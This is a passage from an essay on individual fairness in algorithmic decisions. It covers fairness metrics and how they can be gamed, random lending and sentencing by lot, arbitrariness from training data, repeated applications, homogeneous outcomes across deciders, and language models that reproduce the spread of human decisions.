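The condition can also hold when a procedure ranks applicants backwards. The lender with three applicants accepted them with probabilities 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the best applicant having the highest. If it replaces each probability p with 1 − p, these become 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The distances between them stay the same, although the best applicant now has no chance. The fairness condition allows this reversal, and a lender would avoid it only because its own loss function penalizes it.

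### Gerrymandering

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) looks for subtler manipulations. In politics, gerrymandering means drawing electoral boundaries to favour one side, and Räz uses the word for changing a model so that it still satisfies one measure of fairness but does worse on another. Group measures allow this, and Räz shows that the Lipschitz condition does too.

One method is to flatten part of the probability scale. Suppose a bank lowers every acceptance probability between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, and reduces every probability above 0.5 by 0.1. No two applicants' probabilities end up farther apart than before, so the Lipschitz condition still holds. But the change can hurt one group more than another. Suppose 40 percent of one group and 10 percent of another had probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, averaging 0.45 in each group, and 10 percent of each group had probabilities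 above 0.5. The first group's average probability falls by 0.03 and the second's by 0.015.

The bank could also fold the scale by reversing the order of everyone between 0.5 and 0.6 and lowering everyone above 0.6 by 0.2. An applicant with a probability of 0.6 then drops to 0.4 and ranks below one who stays at 0.5. Again, no distance between applicants increases. Räz acknowledges that these tricks create a gap between groups only if the groups are distributed differently along the scale, and a bank that used them would lose some accuracy. They could also arise without malice, for example if a developer flattened part of a scale by sorting applicants into risk bands.

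A gerrymanderer who controls the metric has much more freedom. Fleisher compares two universities whose models both learn from past admissions. The first university favoured white applicants, and its model learns to do the same. The model predicts success well, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university practised affirmative action, for example by adding points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Its model learns this practice. Each model satisfies individual fairness under a metric that treats race as relevant in the same way the model does. Fleisher thinks the two cases are morally very different, and the idea of similarity does not explain why.

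Räz takes this to its limit. Suppose the files are so detailed that no two people have the same one, perhaps because they include a fingerprint or a photograph, and the metric puts any two different files at distance 1. The institution has then declared everyone different from everyone else, and with total variation distance, every classifier satisfies the condition, whether it decides by rule or by chance.

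Basing similarity on the truth that a model is meant to predict does not necessarily avoid this problem. Räz calls one such proposal *absolute individual fairness*. If two applicants have exactly the same probability of repaying, a probabilistic model must give them the same distribution of predictions. Otherwise, there is no limit on how differently it may treat them. He proves that a model meets this requirement if and only if it never separates people with the same true probability. The requirement therefore demands less when fewer people share a probability, and if a detailed enough description gives each applicant a slightly different one, it again applies to nobody.

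Räz expects the true classes to be very fine, citing the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, a result about when statistical data can be summarized compactly. That theorem concerns samples of growing size, so it isn't obvious that it applies to a single person's file. But the problem doesn't depend on the theorem, because even small differences in the probability of repaying make the requirement vacuous.

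### What the metric can and cannot supply

Defenders of the definition have a good reply to some of this. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to express a society's best current view of who is alike for the purpose at hand, and never claimed that any metric would do. They even imagined that a college might add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. In Binns's example, an admissions panel that concludes adversity lowers one group's scores by 100 points on average can treat a 1500 from that group as equivalent to a 1600 from another. Defenders can therefore say that a racist metric, or one that makes everybody unique, misuses the definition, and that the requirement to write the metric down makes the misuse visible.

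Fleisher points out a problem with this reply. If people must decide which differences it is fair to consider before they can write down the metric, then they can't use the metric to find out what fairness is. Researchers have tried to learn metrics from the judgments of human arbiters, but averaging many arbiters' judgments removes only random errors and leaves any bias the arbiters share. Some values may also be impossible to combine into one number. Fleisher still thinks the definition is useful as one tool among several, which is compatible with most of what its defenders want.

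Räz doubts that a metric is always the right way to express moral judgments. For example, an institution might care more about preserving the order of applicants than about limiting the distances between them.

No metric can rule out some of the bad procedures, such as rejecting everyone or tossing the same coin for everyone. If the probabilities of yes and no are swapped for every person, the new procedure passes under exactly the same metrics as the original. The racist university would fail under a better metric, but no metric can require the student loan scheme to give loans to students who qualify. This is because a metric limits only the differences in how people are treated, and the duty to get each decision right concerns how each person is treated.

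### Drawing lots or finding out

The right decision is less clear for a commercial lender than for the student loan scheme, because it may depend on whether the applicant will repay, which the file doesn't reveal. Suppose that 70 percent of people with a certain file repay their loans, and that refusing someone who would have repaid is as bad as lending to someone who defaults. If the lender accepts everybody with this file, it decides correctly 70 percent of the time. If it accepts each of them with probability 0.7, it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent, because people who would repay are no more likely to be accepted than people who would default.

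This is a version of the first objection to *naive randomization* that *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* collects, that ignoring information one already has is wasteful. The paper's objections all concern methods that randomize some of one group's decisions to match another group's error rates.

The objection is weaker against the gradual acceptance probabilities that Dwork and colleagues had in mind. Those also reduce accuracy somewhat, but someone who values smaller differences in chances between similar applicants may think the loss is justified. The draw between identical applicants is harder to defend in this way, since giving them all the same fixed answer would make their chances just as equal.

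*Active Fairness* proposes gathering more information about difficult cases. A model first estimates a probability from a few facts about a person. If the estimate is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, the system makes a decision. Otherwise it collects another fact and updates the estimate, until the estimate crosses a threshold or further facts stop helping. Hospitals similarly order more tests when a patient's diagnosis is unclear.

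The paper tested a simpler version, which gives each group its own information budget, on data that included a survey of 70,305 Mexican households used to predict poverty. For the same average amount of information per person, both groups compared had substantially lower error rates than under randomization. However, people may have to pay for the extra information or give up some privacy. The method also can't separate people who are alike in every relevant respect, but many applicants look identical to a model only because it has little information about them.

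### Reasons for a refusal

Even if the refused applicant doesn't dispute the odds, he may want to know why the bank refused him when it accepted somebody with the same file. The bank can tell him that his probability of acceptance was 0.7 and which facts kept it from being higher. But nothing distinguished him from the accepted applicant, so the bank can't point to a difference between them.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must state its specific principal reasons or tell the consumer that he can ask for them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and saying that the consumer failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

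A lender that decides by chance would have trouble writing this notice. It could list the rejected applicant's debts and short credit history, which lowered his probability of acceptance to 0.7. But the accepted applicant had the same debts and history, so the notice would explain the rejected applicant's odds and omit the draw that decided his case. Listing the draw as well would be more candid, but a random number is hardly the kind of reason the law requires. A regulator could reasonably object to either notice.

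Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's main duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. An explanation of the system's role could truthfully mention a random draw, so a random decision may be easier to explain under this article than under the American rule, but that would not make it easier to justify.

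Reasons also have practical uses, and deciding by random draw rules out only some of them. An applicant who learns which facts lowered his probability of acceptance can correct an error in his file or pay off a debt before he applies again. But he can't use the explanation to argue that the bank should have accepted him this time, since the bank already agrees that it would have been equally willing to accept him.

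### Sentencing by lot

Time magazine reported that Alan Friess, a New York City Criminal Court judge, offered to decide a repeat offender's sentence in a pickpocketing case by coin toss. Heads meant 30 days in jail and tails meant 20. The coin came up tails, and the episode caused what the magazine called a minor furor.

It is hard to say whom the coin toss wronged. The defendant got the shorter term, and the judge presumably thought either term was acceptable. The defendant had no rival to envy, and he agreed to the toss. Binns describes *luck egalitarianism* as the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck, but not through risks they knowingly chose to take. On that view, if the defendant had lost, the longer term might have been his own responsibility, although he may not have felt free to refuse a bet offered by the judge sentencing him.

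Ten days of the defendant's life still depended on nothing he had done. If 20 days were enough, heads would have added ten more for no purpose, and if 30 were necessary, tails let him off too lightly. If both terms were equally suitable, the judge had a good reason to choose the milder one without a coin. It was the judge's job to decide the sentence, and using a coin toss instead is objectionable even when both possible results are lawful.

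David Lewis's "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989) makes a case for drawing lots in punishment. It begins with a familiar puzzle about two people who each try to kill someone, with the same intent and care. One victim dies and the other survives by luck. The law usually punishes the successful killer much more severely, although the two seem equally guilty.

Lewis compared this practice to an open *penal lottery*, in which everyone convicted of such an attempt draws straws and only those who draw a short one are punished severely. Everyone who is equally guilty runs the same risk, so their punishments are equal if the punishment consists in being exposed to that risk. Existing law may be a disguised lottery of the same kind, with the victim's fate replacing the straw. Lewis did not claim to have shown that a penal lottery is just, but his comparison challenges people who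 condemn the open lottery while accepting the disguised one.

The bank's second premise, that a person's chance is his treatment, can also be applied to prison, where scarcity can't justify a lottery. Suppose that four equally guilty people each deserve five years, and that a draw sends one of them to prison for twenty years and releases the others. All four had an expected sentence of five years, but none of them serves that sentence. The prisoner serves fifteen years more than he deserves, and it would be little comfort to him that the other three had faced the same risk.

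Lewis's lottery is still more defensible than Judge Friess's coin toss because, unlike the toss, it can at least be said to treat equally guilty people equally ex ante. In Lewis's lottery, the court first establishes guilt by evidence, then gives everybody found equally guilty the same draw under a public rule. Friess invented a draw for one defendant, while other pickpockets in the same city presumably received sentences that a judge had thought about.

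### The lottery in the training data

A deterministic model always gives identical applicants the same answer, but chance can still affect its decisions. Training usually begins with a *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices made along the way, and the training data are only one of many samples that someone might have collected. A different seed or sample could easily have produced a different model. If that model would have reversed a person's result, then chance played a part in the decision before the person applied.

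Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much predictions depend on the training sample. They repeatedly resampled the training data, trained a model on each version and compared the predictions for the same people. In one demonstration with the COMPAS reoffending dataset, they trained 100 simple models. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another person.

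Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the probability that two models produced by the same training process agree about a person. If a share p of the models predict "yes", it is approximately

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

If a share p of models would accept an applicant, the probability that two randomly drawn models agree on that applicant is 1 − 2p(1 − p). This ranges from 0.5, when the models are evenly split, to 1, when they all agree, and is 0.58 when 70 percent would accept. Two identical applicants judged by separately drawn models get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and retraining a model between their applications has the same effect as drawing a new one.

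With 101 *random forests*, a common type of model that combines many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7. For each of them, more than 18 percent of the models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter were effectively at 0.5, so their prediction from any one model was like a coin toss. Average differences in error rates between racial groups were relatively small, so an audit of group fairness would have missed most of this inconsistency. On an older dataset for predicting income, most people were above 0.9, but predictions were noticeably less consistent for men than for women.

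These results create a dilemma for the argument from equal chances. Before training, any two people with the same file had the same chance of a favourable model. If equal chances are all a person can ask for, someone whom half the models would have cleared has no complaint when the chosen model labels him a likely reoffender. If he has a complaint, equal prior chances are not enough, and the bank can't use them to defend its own draw either.

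The two kinds of chance do differ. A trained model applies one draw to everybody, so identical people get the same result, as they would with a shared random number. It can also support a more informative explanation. The bank could truthfully say that this model rejected the applicant because of his debts and would have accepted him if they had been smaller. But the bank couldn't explain why it used this model when an equally good one would have accepted him as he was.

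It is also debatable whether the refused applicant ever had the chance in question. Cooper and colleagues simulated datasets that might have existed, but a developer typically has one dataset, which nobody drew at random to give the applicant a chance. A seed is closer to a genuine draw. Cooper and colleagues originally planned to study other sources of variation in training, such as the order of the training examples, but their figures cover only resampled data and do not show how much depends on the seed alone.

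Their remedy is to let the model abstain. They train many versions, use the majority's prediction if self-consistency reaches a chosen level, and otherwise leave the case to some other process. A level of 0.75 requires about 85 percent of the models to agree. On the income data, individual random forests were wrong about 17 percent of the time. The combined model was wrong about 8 percent of the time on the people it classified, and would have been wrong close to 40 percent of the time on those it set aside because their predictions were arbitrary.

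Setting people aside can leave a lot of work for somebody else. Almost half of the COMPAS cases would have fallen below the 0.75 level with random forests. A second method, in which each voter is itself a combination of many models, sets fewer people aside but has a higher error rate, about 14 percent on the income data. The burden may also fall more heavily on one group, as it did on men in the income data.

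Jain and colleagues used similar disagreement between models as a reason to hold a lottery, which makes sense when places are limited. For the student loan scheme, setting such cases aside looks better, because an official can check whether each student meets the criteria and lend to everyone who does. This assumes the official is more reliable than the models, which the scheme would have to test.

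### Whether arbitrariness is the wrong

A decision is *arbitrary* in the relevant sense if it depends on something that gives no reason for it, such as a seed or a coin. Cooper and colleagues consider such decisions intuitively unfair and think that they threaten the legitimacy of automated decision-making. Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, disagree about the general case. They argue that arbitrariness is not of moral concern unless special circumstances apply. In a conference abstract with the same title, *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), they make the point about single decisions: an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong even the person it misclassifies. They observe that the human deciders whom an algorithm replaces had criteria of their own, some of which were arbitrary too. (Their main exception is a person whom the same arbitrary rule shuts out of many opportunities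 at once.)

The student loan scheme wrongs a qualified student when a random draw goes against him, because it denies him a loan to which the law entitles him. He would have the same complaint if an official had refused him after a careful and consistent misreading of the criteria. A private lender that owes neither of two applicants a loan may wrong nobody by tossing a coin. In both cases the entitlement seems to matter more than the randomness, which supports Creel and Hellman, although the loan scheme may look like a counterexample to their view.

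Their view has more trouble with the judge's coin toss, unless an official duty to decide on the merits counts as a special circumstance. The pickpocket had no right to exactly 20 or 30 days, so he can't complain that he was denied the correct sentence, but he could still complain that the judge owed him a judgment and didn't make one. A borrower who is refused a loan has a weaker complaint, because a bank is not a court and ordinarily doesn't owe him a loan. But where the law requires the bank to give specific reasons, he has a claim to a decision for which such reasons exist, and giving him an equal chance doesn't satisfy that claim.

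## Second attempts and chains of decisions

The definition of individual fairness covers one draw of one classifier, but people usually face several decisions. A refused applicant may apply again or go to another bank, and someone who wins a place on a team may then compete for promotion. Two people can have equal chances in each decision and still have very unequal chances of getting what they wanted in the end.

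### Applying again

Suppose the bank makes a fresh draw for every application. An applicant with a 0.7 chance on each draw who can apply up to three times fails to get a loan only if all three draws fail, so he succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973. An identical applicant who can apply only once succeeds with probability 0.7. The metric puts the two at distance 0, and each draw gives them the same chance, but their chances over the whole process differ by 0.273.

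Dwork and Ilvento prove that unequal numbers of attempts can break the Lipschitz condition under any metric that includes a distance strictly between 0 and 1. They admit that this is a bit obvious, but it matters who gets the extra attempts. In their college admissions example, students can apply to more colleges if they can afford the fees, have better counselling or have more time to spend on applications, none of which makes them better students.

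Retries also weaken the bank's selection. An applicant with a 0.2 chance of approval on each attempt has a 0.89 chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts, so a bank that allows unlimited attempts chooses its borrowers largely by persistence.

Cotter and colleagues describe a spam filter that correctly rejects spam 99 percent of the time. If it makes a separate random draw for each message, a spammer who sends 100 copies gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 300 copies, the probability is 95 percent. A deterministic filter stops exact copies, but if it relies on hashing, 100 variants with different spacing would do about as well as 100 copies do against the random filter. Hashing clusters of similar messages gives some protection if the designer foresees which variations spammers will try.

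A bank usually knows who is applying, so it can store its first decision and repeat it whenever the applicant comes back. His chance of approval then stays at 0.7 no matter how often he applies. This guarantees ex post consistency for one person over time, and a refused applicant may ask why two people with identical files shouldn't have it too. The bank can reply that it stores decisions only to hold everyone to a single chance. That is a good reply, but it works only if the bank stores decisions by name. If it stores them by the relevant facts, the second of two identical applicants automatically receives the first one's decision.

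Storing a refusal also bars an applicant permanently because of one unlucky draw. The bank can soften this by storing the random number instead of the decision, and accepting the applicant once his acceptance probability reaches that number. Suppose it refuses someone whose probability is 0.7, and he then pays off a debt and raises it to 0.85. He now has an even chance of a loan, because his stored number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1.

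The other remedy is to limit the number of attempts. A limit of three hardly affects an applicant with a 0.7 chance per attempt, who already has a 0.973 chance of succeeding within three. It restricts weaker applicants more. An applicant with a 0.1 chance per attempt has a 0.271 chance of succeeding within three, but would be almost certain to succeed with unlimited attempts. Even with a limit, the same file may get different answers on different days, and chances are equalised only among people who make the same number of attempts. The bank could make all three draws for everybody, but that is the same as one draw with a higher probability.

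### At least one acceptance

Neither remedy stops a refused applicant from trying another bank. For loans, college places and jobs, getting at least one acceptance is often what matters most. Dwork and Ilvento therefore apply the Lipschitz condition to the probability of at least one acceptance, and call the result *OR fairness*. If the deciders draw independently with acceptance probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, and it may differ between two people x and y by at most d(x, y). They prove that a set of individually fair classifiers can violate OR fairness even if everyone faces all of them.

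Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.05, and every lender accepts the first with probability 0.10 and the second with probability 0.05.

| Independent tries | First applicant | Second applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.401 | 0.250 |
| 40 | 0.985 | 0.871 | 0.114 |
| 60 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.044 |

With two tries, the difference is (p − q)(2 − p − q), which is larger than the original p − q whenever p + q is below 1. In this example, the difference peaks at 13 tries and stays above 0.05 until the 58th. Dwork and Ilvento point out that people generally make fewer than ten applications for loans or college places, so these two applicants would probably stop while the difference was still growing.

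The problem disappears when everyone's chances are high. Suppose a set of lenders satisfies OR fairness and gives everyone at least a 1/2 chance of some acceptance. Dwork and Ilvento prove that OR fairness still holds after adding another individually fair lender that accepts everyone with probability at least 1/2. For example, if two lenders each accept one applicant with probability 0.7 and another with 0.9, the applicants' chances of at least one acceptance are 0.91 and 0.99, so the difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08.

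It is less clear that the growing gap in the table is unfair. Ten tries give both applicants a much better chance than one, and the ratio of the first applicant's chance to the second's falls from 2 to 1.6. The theorem also applies a metric set for a single decision to a whole search. A regulator might reasonably allow larger differences over ten applications than over one.

The choice of distance also matters. If the regulator used the relative distance, with a limit that just permitted chances of 0.10 and 0.05, ten tries would still pass, but 13 or more would fail. The violation would grow with each further try because the second applicant's chance of having no loan shrinks more slowly than the first's.

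Some goods require several acceptances at once. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay the tuition, five need help with a quarter of it, and three need help with all of it. The aid office offers each student full funding with the same probability, say one half. The first two can attend without funding, while the other eight can attend only if they receive it. The admissions and aid offices each treat the students alike by their own standards, but equally qualified students have different chances of attending.

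### One slot and a fixed number of places

Classifiers can also interfere with one another when they compete for the same person. Suppose a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for a website's only advertising slot. The job advertiser bids on two equally qualified people with probability 0.6 each. The household goods advertiser outbids it whenever both bid, and bids on the first person with probability 0.8 and on the second with probability 0.2. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, even though each advertiser may be fair by the metric for its own product.

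Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing how the website settles competing bids can't solve this in general. For any two tasks whose metrics include intermediate distances, and any way of breaking ties, some pair of individually fair classifiers is unfair when combined. An employer could exploit this by advertising a less desirable job heavily to women so that they don't see the better one.

Their remedy is to choose the advertiser first, by a lottery with the same odds for everybody, and then to run only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser has a one-half chance of being picked, both people see the job advertisement with probability 0.3. This leaves more of the website's slots empty. The first person's slot is empty 30 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. Sometimes it is better to remove the competition. For example, a school that offers free breakfast at the same hour as an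 exam preparation class can pack the breakfast in a bag so that students can have both.

Scarce places create a similar dependence between people. Suppose a bank has one loan left and must lend it to one of two identical applicants. It considers them in order, accepting the first with probability 0.7 and otherwise taking the second. Their chances are 0.7 and 0.3, even though the bank's model computed 0.7 for both. Dwork and Ilvento propose shuffling the applicants, then running the classifier down the list until the places are full. If the number of people left equals the number of places left, the institution takes them all. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this selection is individually fair whenever the classifier is. In the loan example, it gives each applicant a one-half chance.

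Shuffling requires some knowledge of who is coming. A company might have one vacancy that it must fill, with identical candidates who arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer. If the company doesn't know whether a second candidate will come, it has to take the first, which leaves any second candidate no chance. If it knows that exactly two will come, it can toss a coin in advance to decide whether to hire the first or the second. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method is fair in every case when the number of candidates is unknown and the order may be unfavourable. This matters in practice because people with friends at a company often hear about its vacancies first.

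A quota can also make a fair selection impossible. Suppose a college has 20 places and needs half its students to pay full tuition. Ten applicants can pay and fifty can't, and the two groups have the same spread of ability. The college must admit all ten who can pay, but only ten of the other fifty. Some applicants who can't pay therefore have at most a 0.2 chance of admission, while equally able applicants who can pay are certain to get in.

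### Fair selection and unfair promotion

A fair selection can still lead to unfair treatment later. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. They assume that similar candidates have similar chances of joining the team and that similar teammates have similar chances of promotion, but neither assumption covers similar people who join different teams.

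In one example, Alice and Frank both have a qualification score of 0.8. Alice's teammates include Eve, who also scores 0.8, and Bob, who scores 0.7. Frank's closest rival is George, who scores 0.6. A promotion rule that favours the highest scorers as far as fairness within each team allows gives Alice a 35 percent chance of promotion and Frank 57 percent. George has a 36 percent chance, slightly higher than Alice's despite his lower score.

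A company could disadvantage minority employees despite good intentions. If it has trouble keeping them, it might put the most talented ones on the same team for mutual support, while spreading talented majority employees across other teams. The minority employees then compete with one another for promotion. Separating them doesn't reliably help. If the company pays everyone on a team the same bonus, based on the team's average performance, a talented person with weak teammates earns less. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan also show that a malicious company can pair most minority employees with slightly better-qualified majority colleagues. An auditor who checked only the teams' average quality would miss this.

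The condition can also hold when chances are measured before hiring but fail when they are measured after. Suppose two candidates at distance 0.1 each have a one-in-ten chance of being hired. The company will certainly promote the first if it hires him, and will never promote the second. Before hiring, their chances of promotion are 0.1 and 0, so the condition holds. After both are hired, their chances are 1 and 0, so it fails. The paper therefore considers both measures, and suggests measuring after hiring for promotions or bonuses that come long after it.

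The simplest safeguard is a promotion rule that ignores teammates, because any fair hiring process is then enough. If the rule depends on teammates, the company should give similar candidates similar chances of getting each kind of position on a team. Two positions are the same kind if no permitted promotion rule would treat the people in them very differently. Hiring Alice mainly alongside Eve, and Frank mainly alongside George, breaks this requirement.

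For some rules, replacing one team member with a similar person changes little. A weaker condition is then enough if chances are measured before hiring. A candidate whose overall chance of being hired is at least as good as another's must also be at least as likely to join any given set of teammates. Dwork and Ilvento's shuffling method meets this condition. For chances measured after hiring, the 2020 paper offers a different procedure. Each candidate first passes or fails a separate weighted coin toss, with similar weights for similar people. If enough pass, the company picks the team from them at random, and otherwise it starts again.

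### Refused by every lender

The table of repeated applications assumed that lenders draw independently. Suppose ten lenders each accept an applicant with probability 0.7. If they draw independently, all ten refuse him with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all buy their decisions from one vendor, which makes a single draw for each applicant, all ten refuse him with probability 0.3. In both cases, his chance at each lender is 0.7 and the average number of acceptances is seven.

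OR fairness allows the shared draw, because two identical applicants would still have the same 0.7 chance of at least one loan. It can even favour sharing. With one shared draw, the applicants whose chances were 0.10 and 0.05 stay only 0.05 apart after ten lenders. The shared draw satisfies the condition by leaving both worse off, since all ten lenders refuse them 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 35 and 60 percent under separate draws.

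In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term *outcome homogenization* for the same people getting bad results from every decider. They measure it by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the deciders' failures were independent. The ratio is 1 for the ten lenders with separate draws and about 50,800 for the ten with a shared draw.

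The ratio can be high even when deciders share nothing. Suppose ten lenders all accept the same half of applicants for certain, and each accepts the others with probability 0.4, using separate random draws. Each lender refuses 30 percent of applicants overall, and about 0.3 percent are refused by all ten. That is 512 times the expected share, because some applicants are weaker than others.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of sharing more directly by training models for different tasks on either the same examples or separate samples from the same source. Their data included German credit records and American census data. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often, although the error rates were nearly identical. There were exceptions, and the effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit of groups could miss it.

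Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch produced more homogeneous failures than models built on a shared one, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suggest that the shared model's broader training data kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines predictions from 2020 to 2022 by commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It covers eleven datasets, with three systems for each. The table shows four of the datasets. Multiplying the three error rates gives the expected share of cases that all three systems get wrong.

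| Dataset | Error rates | All wrong, expected | All wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 |
| Facial emotions (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| Sentiment (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |

Improving the systems did little for the people whom every system had failed. When one system improved, both of the others had failed on 27 percent of the cases it could have corrected, but on only 10 percent of the cases it did correct. Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, and none of them was a case that both rivals had got wrong.

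These figures measure classification errors by systems that are now several years old, so they don't show how often lenders or employers refuse the same people. Some cases may also be harder for every system, but Toups and colleagues deliberately don't correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model or person may be easy for another. They report that people had no trouble labelling the facial expressions that all three systems got wrong. But human decisions can be homogeneous too. On a set of skin images, dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models', although only the models' results became more homogeneous on darker skin.

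Sharing of decision systems is common enough in hiring to be a concern. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 figure from HireVue, which sells hiring software, that it had 700 client companies. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes such concentration partly to the fact that few deciders can afford to build their own systems. It also reports Creel and Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if the shared system is accurate overall.

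Whether a universal refusal is unfair depends on the case. Bommasani and colleagues note that some people must go without a job if there are more candidates than vacancies, and that every law firm may rightly reject someone who hasn't passed the bar exam. If ten lenders draw separately, an applicant is almost certain to get a loan from one of them, which may not help him if he is unlikely to repay. The complaint is strongest when all ten would have been willing to accept a person but all refused him because of a single draw.

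Lenders could avoid this if each of the ten drew its own random threshold and applied it to every applicant. Two identical applicants would then get the same answer at any given lender, and the chance that both go without a loan would be only about 6 in a million. But each lender's total would be very unpredictable, as with any shared threshold.

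## Language models matched to the spread of human decisions

Suppose the bank hands its decisions to a language model that answers "accept" or "refuse" as often as its loan officers would. Seven in ten officers would accept files like those of the two identical applicants, so the model accepts each with probability 0.7. This applies distributional pluralism, the aim of giving each answer as often as a chosen population does, to a decision about a person. The bank can now explain where the probability comes from. Whether that makes the draw fairer depends on why the officers disagree and whether the model gives both applicants the same probability.

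### What a 70 to 30 split can contain

The officers may disagree, with seven always accepting a file like this one and three always refusing it. Alternatively, every officer may be inconsistent, accepting such a file on seven days out of ten and refusing it on the others. Or many officers may have been undecided and ticked a box only because the form required it.

The overall split doesn't distinguish lasting disagreement from inconsistency. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, make the same point about language models that judge which of two candidate answers is better. In their example, two judges each pick candidate A half the time. One is equally likely to pick A or B however its instructions are worded, while the other always picks A under half of the wordings and always picks B under the rest. Telling them apart requires repeated calls, both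 with the same wording and with different ones.

Their mathematics also works with officials in place of wordings:

chance that two officials differ = average chance that one official decides the same file differently a second time + twice the variance of the officials' acceptance rates.

Suppose half the officers accept a certain kind of file with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. Two officers picked at random then reach different decisions on such a file 42 percent of the time. Inconsistency within each officer accounts for 34 of those percentage points, and lasting disagreement between officers accounts for the other 8. The table gives the chance that two identical files get different results under three explanations of the same 70 to 30 split.

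| Why the officers split | One officer decides both files | Separately drawn officers |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting disagreement only | 0% | 42% |
| Half accept at 0.9, half at 0.5 | 34% | 42% |
| Inconsistency only | 42% | 42% |

A model that samples a new answer for each file produces the 42 percent in every row. It reproduces the split in human decisions, but as if all of it came from inconsistency.

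Indecision doesn't appear in the formula, because a forced choice records an undecided officer as a yes or a no. To measure it, researchers have to offer a third answer. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Gets the Kidney?* by adding a coin flip to choices between two patients who need the same kidney. People used the coin in most scenarios. The language models rarely did, and for most of them, rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference.

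Court records suggest a fourth explanation: the files were not really alike. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. They built sets of simple decision trees to predict whether each magistrate would release a defendant without requiring cash bail. For about 18 percent of decisions, every good tree for that magistrate predicted the wrong outcome, and these decisions at first looked inconsistent. But when the researchers read the paperwork for 100 such cases, they attributed every one to an error on a form, to criminal history from another county, or to details that the database didn't record. For example, two family assaults could have the same entries in the data although one was far more violent.

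Suppose ten applicants have the same recorded file, and an officer who interviews them accepts seven and refuses three because of what he learns. A model trained on these decisions learns to accept such files with probability 0.7. On average it accepts seven of the ten and agrees with the officer on only 58 percent of applicants, because the file omits what he learned and the model chooses at random.

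### Describing opinion and deciding cases

A model meant to describe opinion, as in the simulated polls mentioned earlier, should reproduce lasting disagreement. Inconsistency is less interesting, but someone testing a questionnaire may want the model to reproduce it too, since real respondents will also answer carelessly. Indecision is best reported as a separate answer, because a simulation that replaces "don't know" with a random choice between yes and no overstates how many people hold a view.

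A loan or bail decision is different because the person receives only one draw from the distribution. Inconsistency has no benefit in these cases. If an officer would have accepted the same file on another day, his refusal doesn't express a view that should determine a share of the outcomes. Indecision is a reason to look again, ask for another document or bring in a colleague. A coin toss is a good response only when the resource is scarce and people have equal claims to it, as with the kidney.

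The case for reproducing lasting disagreement is stronger. If three in ten careful loan officers think a certain level of debt is too high, and nobody can show that they are wrong, always following the majority ignores their view, while choosing at random in proportion to the officers' views would apply it to about three files in ten. But it is hard to see who benefits. The officers are not entitled to decide a share of the applications, and an applicant judged by the minority view gains nothing from that view having its proper weight across all the bank's decisions. If the disagreement is about what the lending rules should be, the bank could have the officers debate or vote, then apply the result to everyone.

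As a middle course, the model can report how officials would split on a case without sampling a decision from that split. Dickerson and colleagues recommend something close to this. An official who reads that about 30 percent of his colleagues would refuse this file learns that the case is contested, and he can then decide it himself and take responsibility for the decision.

### The lottery among officials

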